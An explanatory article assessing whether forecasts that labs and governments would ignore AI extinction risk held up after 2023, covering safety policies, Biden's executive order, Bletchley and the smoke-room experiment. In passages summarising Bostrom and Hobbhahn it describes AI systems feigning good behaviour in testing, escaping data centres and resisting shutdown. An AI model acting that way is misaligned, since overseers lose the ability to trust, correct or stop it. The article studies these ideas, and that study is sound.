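# Predictions that institutions would ignore AI risk, and the record since 2023

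## The forecasts and the events of 2023 in outline

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all or nearly all people. Writers on the subject mostly mean systems that do not yet exist, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks, and whatever more capable systems come after it. People might use such a system as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Or developers might unknowingly train a system whose goals differ from their own and find that they cannot stop it once it acts on those goals. The early writers worried most about this loss of control, because a developer could cause it while trying to build something useful. Many of them also expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help, which would leave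 little time between a harmless system and a dangerous one.

The best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Researchers at MIRI and many contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, held similar views. Besides their forecast about machines, they predicted that laboratories and governments would go on dismissing the danger until it was too late to act. One forecast could be right and the other wrong, since institutions might neglect a technology that turns out harmless or work hard on a problem that proves too difficult for them.

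Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that AGI would have no fire alarm, his term for a signal that makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. His argument rested partly on a scenario in which a small team builds AGI in obscurity and it then improves itself within weeks, leaving the public nothing to react to beforehand. Another writer from the same circle allowed for warning shots, which are visible and serious AI failures or near misses that leave time to respond, but expected the public to forget them within days. One of the group's critics later used the term "inattentive humanity" for their shared assumption that society will not notice AI risk, or will not act on it, in time.

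In 2023, extinction risk from AI became part of the public positions of scientists, companies and governments, a shift called "mainstreaming" here. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, set off this shift when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A British minister called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

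### Words, written rules and costly action

A delivery company whose drivers keep having accidents because the schedule leaves them no time to rest could respond in three ways. It changes only its words if the director gives interviews about road safety, paints a slogan on the vans and signs an industry pledge, but leaves the schedule as it was. It changes its rules if it writes into the drivers' handbook that nobody drives more than nine hours a day, and an inspector can then catch it breaking them. It takes a costly action only if it hires more drivers or turns down a contract that nine-hour days cannot meet. For an AI developer, a costly action is a step for safety that loses it time, revenue or competitive position.

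How far the events of 2023 count against the pessimists depends on what they predicted. Public statements are enough to refute the prediction that nobody important would admit the danger, but only actions that involved giving something up can refute the prediction that nobody would make sacrifices because of it.

Much of what drew attention in 2023 was public statements. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures. It asked for a substantial sacrifice, though signing it required little of most signers. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear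 war. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the sentence alongside its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In a preamble, the Center wrote that people could find it difficult to voice such concerns, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. It also hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the gravest risks seriously, in a passage that AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* reprinted. A public list of eminent names is about as close as a private body can come to supplying the signal that Yudkowsky thought would never arrive, though it doesn't oblige the signers to do anything.

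Governments chose milder language. At a summit in November at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint declaration, according to a UK government press release (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and "unintended issues of control", but does not use the word "extinction". In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum rated the wording a "maybe B+" and remarked that the governments had not mentioned an AI takeover or the death of everyone.

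A voluntary commitment, which falls between a statement and a rule, is a public promise by a company to a government with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July, seven companies made the eight promises listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Some are definite enough for an outsider to notice a breach, such as the promise to test systems before release with some help from independent experts. Others, such as the promise to prioritise research on societal risks, are so vague that a company could hardly break them. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a bridge to government action. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington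 think tank, had already said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this first step had to lead to binding regulation. The deal at Bletchley under which governments would test new models before release was also voluntary, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, thought binding requirements were likely to be needed, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says*.

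President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), legally required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models of their time, also began to write rules for themselves. A safety policy, or frontier safety framework, is a company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Anthropic (2023) announced its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), delivered at Bletchley, Anthropic's chief executive explained that if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would neither deploy it nor train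 a more powerful one until certain safeguards were in place. He noted that he was the first head of a major AI company able to describe such a policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It limited release to models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards, and further development to models that scored "high" or lower.

These policies concern catastrophe, a wider category than extinction. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's threshold was similar economic damage or severe harm to many people, and it noted that this included existential risk. A company could therefore justify most of its policy by the risks of bioweapons and computer crime. Both companies also covered loss of control to some degree. OpenAI made "model autonomy"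 one of its four risk categories and wrote that a model able to do AI research unaided could start runaway self-improvement.

Sacrifices are harder to find in the 2023 record. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy is its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fall behind. That would be expensive if it happened, but Anthropic also assured customers in September that the policy would not alter current uses of its chatbot, Claude, or interrupt the service. In a submission to the Bletchley summit, OpenAI wrote that it planned to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to aligning superintelligence, which means making an AI far more capable than people do what people intend. Anthropic had already made a smaller sacrifice in its executives' time. Amodei said that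 he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half.

### Timeline

The record after 2023 is mixed. Anthropic replaced its policy in October 2024 with a new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), and revised it again the next spring in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, as NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* confirms. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, later called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

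| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a pause of at least six months | Words |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Words |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies give the White House voluntary commitments; eight more follow on 12 September | Words, some as definite as rules |
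| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first company safety policy | Written rule |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Written rule with legal force |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park; the UK launches an AI Safety Institute and the US announces one | Words, and new public bodies |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its safety policy in a beta version | Written rule |
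| 2024 | Anthropic puts a revised policy into effect on 15 October | Written rule, revised |
| 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 on 20 January | Written rule, withdrawn |
| 2026 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" on 24 March | Words |

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Ministers created the British one by making an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) stated that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which comes close to directly addressing the fear of a danger that nobody sees coming.

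### The problem of attribution

Suppose a developer holds back a model for a month of extra testing. It may have done so because its leaders fear extinction, or because the public has begun to. It may also have done so because large customers will not buy a system that leaks their data, because its lawyers worry about liability, because it had an embarrassing accident the week before, or because it set the schedule before anyone outside took an interest. The delay looks the same to an observer in every case, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the change in opinion.

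A company's motive for testing its models does not matter to the question of whether institutions acted, but it affects what the company tests for and whether it continues. A company that tests because its customers insist will test for what customers notice, and few customers will notice whether a model would deceive its developers at some later date. If the motive is press attention, the company may stop testing when that attention fades.

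The events of 2023 offer examples of nearly every rival explanation, of which prior practice is the clearest. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes the promised red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as something many AI companies already did. Anthropic wrote that its policy's measures for models of the time represented its current standards and overlapped heavily with its White House commitments. Even the pause letter had a precedent inside the industry, an earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in the letter, that it might "at some point" be important to agree on limits to the growth of computing power for the most advanced projects.

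Government pressure is another possible explanation. In a statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November 2023, ministers reported that they had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Companies also knew that an executive order was coming, and a firm that writes its own rules early can hope to influence the official ones. Amodei told the governments at Bletchley that he saw company policies as a prototype for regulation. Self-promotion is also a possible explanation. On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a product that might end the world would have to be powerful.

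OpenAI published its framework a month after its board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back. Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI unveils AI risk assessment guidelines* (2023) reported the two events together. Before the dismissal, however, OpenAI had told the Bletchley summit that it was setting up a Preparedness team to track the same risks. The crisis may have affected the framework's timing or wording, but the plan cannot have originated as an attempt to repair the company's reputation afterward.

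The forecasts are also hard to judge because the first company policy came partly from people who had worried about extinction well before 2023. Amodei credited the idea of responsible scaling policies to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and Anthropic thanked the center's evaluation team for its help. If the forecast was that institutions would ignore the danger when left to themselves, an institution that acted on the advice of worried people does not clearly refute it. It does count against the stronger claim that institutions would ignore such advice too.

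### What each kind of evidence can show

Psychologists' experiments on bystanders provide evidence about the mechanism behind the fire alarm argument. Because the experimenter decides who sits alone and who sits with others, these experiments can show that the presence of passive people changes what a person does. But they cannot show that the same effect occurs in ministries and companies, which have months to deliberate and staff whose job is to raise problems.

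Public statements show who was willing to say what, and when. They help test a forecast that respectable people would stay silent, but are little help in predicting what those people will give up. Surveys include people who don't sign statements, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future, but a respondent could agree while thinking mainly of unemployment or propaganda.

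Government acts carry more weight because officials can enforce laws and companies must plan around them. But each act reflects one government's position at one time, and a successor can quickly undo it, as happened with Biden's order. An observer also has to check whether an agency ever used its powers.

Readers can compare policy texts clause by clause to see how a company's promises changed from year to year, but the texts give little evidence of whether the company kept them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* that a company that both releases models and tests them has "a temptation to make the tests too easy". A policy may also describe procedures that do not exist yet. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that OpenAI claimed to be adopting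 its framework while the tests in it were only illustrative and the promised risk scorecard had not appeared.

Outside audits go further by checking whether companies keep their promises, but auditors without access to a company's internal records can score only what it discloses. They will therefore underrate a careful company that publishes little, and may overrate one that publishes a lot. Counts of safety staff and computing power come closer to measuring what a company spends on safety, as long as it does not relabel ordinary product work as safety.

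Decisions to delay, restrict or cancel a model are the best evidence that companies will make sacrifices for safety, but the motives behind them are also the hardest to establish. A company may release a model late because it lacks chips or the model is disappointing, and it has an incentive to cite safety instead. Outsiders may also undercount these sacrifices, because a developer can drop a dangerous project without telling anyone.

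## What the pessimists predicted, in their own words

The writers who expected advanced AI to end in catastrophe expected institutions to fail in different ways. Some thought outsiders would see nothing until the end. Others thought people would see accidents and learn the wrong lesson, or would become frightened and pass useless laws. Later summaries tend to merge these forecasts. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the main holders of an early view in which AI development goes from "seems fine" to "we lose" with no meaningful warning shot in between. That is a fair summary of what Yudkowsky described in 2011, but it only partly fits Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's own later essay.

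### From the basement to the sandbox, 2011 to 2014

In 2011 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the transcript. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues "tend to visualize" a scenario he described with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, an AI programming team much like those of the time combines some deep new insights with published science, then works out of sight until its AI is smart enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky called the resulting recursive self-improvement an intelligence explosion, and expected it to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

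In this scenario, the team gives no warning for institutions to ignore. An audience member suggested that companies have good reasons to release partial results, which would make the approach to AGI more gradual. Yudkowsky answered that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. He added, to laughter, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement." Someone else asked whether governments might try to keep AI secret. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as he could tell, what happens when a government tries to develop AI is "nothing", though that might change over the next few decades. He was talking about governments as builders of AI, so he was not predicting how they would regulate it.

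Hanson thought the basement scenario was unlikely, though worth some people's time. He compared it to a Bond villain inventing a whole arsenal on a private island. He argued that real innovations build up from many contributors, who copy one another and hire one another's staff. He believed the growth rate of the world economy had jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that later pioneers gained a smaller advantage because others could imitate them or trade with them. He expected the builders of AI to share parts and standards in the same way. His one exception was a computer copy of a scanned human brain, because an almost correct copy would not work at all, so the first team to get one right might leap ahead.

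Hanson's forecast implies that governments would have years to watch AI progress gradually, but he did not claim that they would respond wisely. Events have supported him on the first point, since the frontier developers of the 2020s sell their systems to the public and release new versions every few months.

In a 2013 post on LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked whether the world's elites, meaning its most powerful decision-makers, would handle the creation of AI well without special efforts by people worried about the risk. His reasons for doubt were that otherwise smart people talked nonsense about AI safety, that elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis and climate change, and that AI might arrive suddenly. He also gave reasons for hope. Performance in fields such as computer vision and speech recognition had mostly improved smoothly, so visible signs would probably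 come before AGI. He argued that elites who see a danger in time often act on it, as they had by paying to track asteroids, and that they would have a stronger selfish motive to act on AI than they had on climate change.

Muehlhauser wrote that he did not endorse this argument, so he should not be counted among the optimists. Still, his post describes how the pessimists' forecast might fail. Slow progress would produce visible signs, and leaders would act to protect themselves.

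Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, imagined a society that pays a good deal of attention to AI failures. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he described AI spreading into trains, cars, household robots and weapons. Occasionally a system fails badly, as when a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a military drone fires at innocent people. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement. In the public debate that follows, some people call for tighter oversight and others for systems with more common sense. Engineers build the smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from the data that "The smarter the AI, the safer it is."

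A research group then gets promising results with a general AI that can improve itself. It tests the AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program away from the outside world, and the AI behaves better as its intelligence grows. Bostrom counted the "strikes" against "any remaining Cassandra" who objected at this stage:

- Earlier alarmists had a history of "being repeatedly proven wrong".
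- The record showed smarter systems to be more reliable.
- Large industries had an interest in the work, and so did national economies, armed forces and many prestigious scientists.
- Researchers had pursued the goal for the better part of a century and would not stop just before reaching it.
- The AI had passed a careful evaluation.

Bostrom used the term "the treacherous turn" for a scenario in which an AI cooperates while it is too weak to win. Researchers let it out of confinement, and once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning.

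In Bostrom's story, researchers test carefully and the public debates safety and ethics, so he was not predicting negligence. The tests mislead people because a weak AI with hostile goals has a reason to behave well. Bostrom wrote that "it could be the case" that a good safety record deceives people in this way, but he did not claim that it would. The society in his story has public disasters, but none that reveal an AI's hostile goals. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as an accident that does reveal them.

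A reviewer at the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) thought this chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", was the most important in the book, but predicted that critics would attack some of its reasoning as weak. The treacherous turn is hard to test, because an optimist and a follower of Bostrom would both expect a weak AI to behave well. Years of good behaviour would not settle their disagreement. Bad behaviour is more informative. If AI systems deceive their developers or break out of test environments while people can still stop them, the public gets the evidence missing from Bostrom's story, and the people who raised the alarm gain credibility.

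### The fire alarm essay, 2017

Yudkowsky published his essay on the fire alarm in October 2017. He wrote it for people who thought AGI was too far off for useful safety work and planned to start once some future event showed it was near. To explain what an ordinary fire alarm does, he described a psychology experiment in which groups of people sat still while smoke filled the room. He observed that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, yet people leave when they hear an alarm and hesitate when they see smoke. He thought they hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, though they believe they are just unsure whether there is a fire. An alarm "tells us that it's socially okay to react" because it makes the danger common knowledge.

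He then gave five arguments against waiting for a sign, one of them borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today, and anyone with a good reason to wait would have a schedule of what to do and when. Nobody had produced such a schedule for AGI, so Yudkowsky concluded that people were putting the work off.

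Yudkowsky next gave examples from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one himself. Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so the feeling is no guide to the date.

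Outsiders are in a worse position than Wright and Fermi to predict an invention, because its date depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most people judge by what they know themselves. Researchers also tend to judge by how hard their own work feels. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But companies pay leading researchers to work on whatever is still difficult, so their work will feel hard right up to the end.

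Finally, he doubted that confident forecasts of a distant AGI came from any model of progress. At a conference, he had asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that no system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to interpret. Within months, researchers made a large and unexpected advance on that test, though they did not reach 80%.

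He also cited a survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and collectively gave even odds of this within 121 years. Others forecast the same for every task, and gave 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were giving socially desirable answers to a question they could not answer. Readers of the essay offered another explanation. The first group had just given dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent. If so, the forecasts would still look careless, but the gap would not be evidence of social pressure.

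These five arguments support uncertainty about dates, and they count equally against confident predictions that AGI is near and that it is far. Yudkowsky needed a further step to conclude that no alarm would come. He argued that any impressive AI result could mean either that the method was powerful or that the task was easier than people had thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess was easy. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had recently mastered the board game Go, did show progress towards generality, but he knew that anyone could argue the opposite. The evidence would therefore always be open to dispute. He concluded, "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." Near the end he put it more exactly, predicting "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI".

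In his conclusion, Yudkowsky made a prediction about experts. He wrote that leading scientists had said they would believe AGI was imminent only if they could see how to build it with their current tools, stopped finding their work difficult, or were very impressed by an AI that seemed smart in conversation. He equated the last of these with "the AI actually being an AGI already", so it would come too late to serve as a warning. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader of the essay asked whether a program that seemed smart in conversation must be an AGI. The answer is surely no, so at least one of the signs he had listed as useless arrived early enough to be useful.

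Yudkowsky qualified his flat "Period". He wrote that the world was "probably going to occupy our present epistemic state until very near the end", and allowed that signs "might become so blatant, very soon before the end" that people would feel free to say AGI was perhaps ten years off. He expected that even then the ordinary researcher would see an enormous challenge in the distance, and prestigious heads of major research groups "will still be writing articles decrying the folly" of worrying about the destruction of all life. He gave a good deal of weight to the possibility that outsiders would see little before the event, like the public before Hiroshima, but his argument does not depend on it. He also granted that some future event might change the general mood, though he could not see how.

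He gave two accounts of what would happen if people did wake up. The first was pessimistic. Under the "law of continued failure", a country careless enough to protect its citizens' bank accounts with a nine-digit number will not become competent after criminals steal a hundred million of those numbers. Likewise, authorities who had dismissed the danger of AGI would by default "still be saying silly things later". The second was more hopeful. If everyone came to know that AGI was close and agreed on the right response, he wrote, that response would probably no longer be neglected, and anyone who had waited until then would be too late to help much. On this account, institutions lack common knowledge and would act once they had it.

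Readers disputed that no one could make an alarm. One pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, so a community might choose a milestone in advance and train itself to respond. Another proposed that a catastrophic accident with a narrow AI, such as a virus attack on a nuclear power station, could serve as an "AI Chernobyl".

### The forecasts of 2022

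By 2022 AI companies were publishing impressive systems every few months, and the argument had moved from whether anyone would see the danger to what they would do about it. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a numbered list he posted that June, is mostly about why the technical problem is hard. He argued that developers must make the first dangerously capable system safe on the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He also argued that the leading companies could not solve the problem by agreeing to hold back. Computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker groups would soon be able to build the same thing, and restraint would only buy time unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He judged that the existing field of AI safety was making almost no progress on the problems that mattered, and that a civilisation likely to survive would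 have made a plan decades earlier.

He stated all this firmly, but much of it could be true even in a world that took the danger seriously. According to "AGI Ruin," people would still die even if a company adopted careful rules and a government enforced them, because the rules would not reach every developer or the alignment methods would not work. Evidence that people have become more worried does not bear on that claim.

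Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky two weeks later with lists of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that catastrophically risky systems might exist soon, that experts probably would not agree on this until such systems posed a substantial risk every year, and that there might well be no fire alarm. Even if experts did agree, he saw a good chance that the world would respond in a completely unproductive way. He disagreed about the pace and shape of progress. He expected AI to speed up research a great deal before any system could overpower humanity, which would give people early systems to study. He also thought developers could use safe systems to demonstrate the dangers of unsafe ones convincingly. His forecast leaves room for institutions to learn but does not imply that they will.

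Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, doubted that a serious accident would wake governments up. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalled advice he gave early in 2021 to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He urged them to do everything they could to make government policy on biological risks sane after COVID-19, as practice for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study them. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and the research had little economic weight behind it, resting by his account on "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool". Yet he wrote that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that if the world could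 not agree to ban this research after such a warning, it would hardly restrain AI, where far more money favours pressing ahead and the case for catastrophe is more abstract.

Soares considered two replies. The first was that perhaps the government action AI requires is small and need not be precise. He found it hard to understand why this was a reason for hope. The second was that perhaps governments listen to senior advisers, and the people who worried about pandemics were still too junior. He had some sympathy with this reply, but asked why the voices of reason should be so much louder in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

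Commenters criticised Soares for generalising from a single case. One listed threats that governments had acted on, sometimes before any harm occurred, including the Y2K bug and asteroid impacts. Another, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, came away thinking that policy was easy to influence. A third described how Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill, and a reply noted that smaller sums had survived. Defending Soares, another commenter argued that AGI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so even a response as good as the one to Y2K would fall short. That defence changes the question from whether governments respond to warnings at all, which Soares's evidence concerned, to whether they would respond better than any government in history.

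The last of these forecasts, *The next decades might be wild* (Hobbhahn, 2022), is speculative fiction about what its author would expect to see if AI became able to transform the world by about 2036. In the story, a series of alarming incidents occurs in the 2030s. Criminals use a stolen drug-design model to make a pathogen, which kills about 1,000 people after its release at Dubai airport. An AI assistant gathers a cult of isolated people to help it escape from its data centre. A medical AI hacks a computing cluster and resists shutdown until people physically destroy the facility. Legislators pass no major law in response to the pathogen, because it "only killed 1000 people", and the public forgets it within a week. Other incidents are "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill".

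In Hobbhahn's story, the public does pay some attention to AI risk. By the 2030s AI safety is an ordinary academic subject, the largest developers have had safety teams since the 2020s, and voters demand regulation as they did for banks after 2008. Governments respond with laws that "basically achieve nothing" beyond making those governments more popular. Hobbhahn said he was not confident in the details, and he meant much of the story as an extrapolation from ordinary incentives.

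Stefan Schubert, commenting on the post, doubted the comparison with oil spills. He argued that people understand oil spills, so even if one upsets them, they don't expect it to lead to a series of worse ones. Harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful each year would also make them fear the next accident. By this reasoning, a disaster's novelty may matter more than its size, and even small AI incidents could produce a strong reaction, though Schubert did not predict that the reaction would be sensible.

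### Five claims to test

Together, these writers made five claims about institutions. The table lists who made each claim, how firmly they held it, and an observation that would count against it.

| Claim | Who made it, and how firmly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed signal comes before AGI | Yudkowsky in 2017, flatly; Christiano in 2022, as likely | Experts, officials and companies openly accept a shared sign that action is due |
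| Scientists and officials go on dismissing the danger | Yudkowsky in 2017, firmly about research heads and as a default for authorities; Bostrom, as a possibility | Most heads of leading laboratories, and major governments, treat the danger as serious |
| Developers press on without serious precautions | Bostrom, as a possibility, with careful but misleading tests; Yudkowsky in 2022, firmly, that restraint by some only buys time | Leading developers give up time or revenue over a danger, and their rivals do not simply replace them |
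| Incidents change little | Soares, "probably"; Hobbhahn, in a scenario he held loosely; Yudkowsky in 2017, as a default | An incident leads to binding rules or costly company decisions that nobody had planned before it |
| Whatever response comes is inadequate | Yudkowsky in 2022, firmly; Soares, about governments; Hobbhahn, in his scenario; Christiano, as a good chance | The response meets a standard that the critic set in advance |

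Yudkowsky's claim about a signal, as he worded it, can hardly be proved wrong. He required a sign that "everyone knows and agrees on", so the claim would stand if a single eminent sceptic disagreed. He also wrote that any general panic would come about by coincidence and be "based on terrible reasoning", which lets him discount a public reaction in advance. But his argument depends on the fear of looking foolish, and that fear can be tested for. If researchers and ministers can call for action on extinction risk without harming their reputations, the obstacle he described is gone, even though they still disagree about dates.

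Dismissal is the easiest of the five to check, because people dismiss things in public. It is harder to decide how many people must do so for the prediction to count as true. Yudkowsky predicted that research heads would still be mocking the worry when AGI was nearly complete. He plainly meant the prevailing view. A prediction that some experts will disagree is safe on almost any subject, so the fair test is what most leaders of the field say and how officials respond to them.

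None of the writers defined what would count as a serious precaution. The developers in Bostrom's story run the kind of tests that companies now write into their safety policies, so the existence of such tests cannot refute him. A company making a sacrifice for safety would count against him, because the developers in his story refuse to make one. It would not refute "AGI Ruin", which argues that restraint at the leading companies would not be enough even if it happened.

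Hobbhahn's version of the fourth claim is unusually precise. If an AI-related disaster killed far fewer than 1,000 people and a major law followed, he would be wrong by a wide margin. Soares wrote more loosely that warning shots would not change "the picture", but his analogy with gain-of-function research gives a definite test, namely whether countries agree on a global ban or something equally demanding. A commenter on his post offered another test, a prediction market in which traders put a 7% chance on a prominent event leading mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. As another commenter suggested, an incident can also change what developers do without any new law, and a test that looks only at legislation would miss those changes.

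The claim that institutions' response is inadequate is the hardest to refute. Until someone solves the problem of controlling advanced AI, a pessimist can call any response inadequate, and if the catastrophe comes, nobody will be left to judge the forecast. The claim is definite when a writer names a standard first, as Yudkowsky did when he asked for a worldwide halt. But a critic who turns to it after losing the argument over whether institutions would dismiss the risk has changed the subject. That charge doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, Soares and Hobbhahn, at least over the idea itself, because each had described an inadequate response in print before 2023.

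## The bystander experiments behind the fire alarm argument

In his fire alarm argument, Yudkowsky explains why people who sense danger do nothing by drawing on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They began studying bystanders after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping. Later researchers have questioned that story, but it led Latané and Darley to ask whether the presence of other people makes each person less likely to act.

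### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) described inviting male Columbia University students to an interview about life at an urban university. Each student filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes the experimenters began to blow artificial smoke through a small wall vent, and by the end it was thick enough to obscure vision. They ended the session when someone came out to report the smoke, or after six minutes if nobody did.

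| Who was in the room | Participants | Reports within six minutes | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 students (75%) | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 student (10%) | 10% |
| Three students, none of them actors | 24, in 8 groups | Someone reported it in 3 groups (38%) | 5 of 8 groups failed to report it |

Yudkowsky's figures are correct, but he wrote that the smoke made the groups of three cough. Latané and Darley described the coughing among students who sat with the actors.

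The result for the groups of three is worse than it looks, because a larger group has more people who might speak up. If each student had acted independently, with the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as a student alone, all three would have stayed silent less than 2% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups. The samples were small, and if one more student with the actors had reported the smoke, the rate for those students would have doubled from 10% to 20%. But the gap between 75% and 10% is too wide for one or two decisions to explain.

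### Pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when people privately doubt something but wrongly infer from one another's behaviour that nobody else does. In the waiting room, a student notices the smoke and is unsure what it means. Before showing any concern, he glances at the other two to see whether they are worried. They are doing the same while trying to look calm, so he decides that the smoke is probably harmless. His calm appearance then reassures them.

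This account leaves open whether the students misjudged the danger or were too embarrassed to act on it. Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that other people's calm changes what a person thinks is happening. The students who had stayed said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire, and some suggested steam or air-conditioning vapour. Yudkowsky put more weight on embarrassment.

People who have misjudged the danger need better evidence, which they might get from seeing somebody else worry, but people who are embarrassed to react need permission. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm gives them that permission. Everyone in the building hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so a person can leave without looking nervous.

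Yudkowsky proposed a way for readers to check whether they were in the same position over AI. Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and feels that this is too uncertain to act on. The reader then imagines that everyone on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on the right policy for that level of risk. If acting now feels quite different, uncertainty about the date was not the real reason for hesitating.

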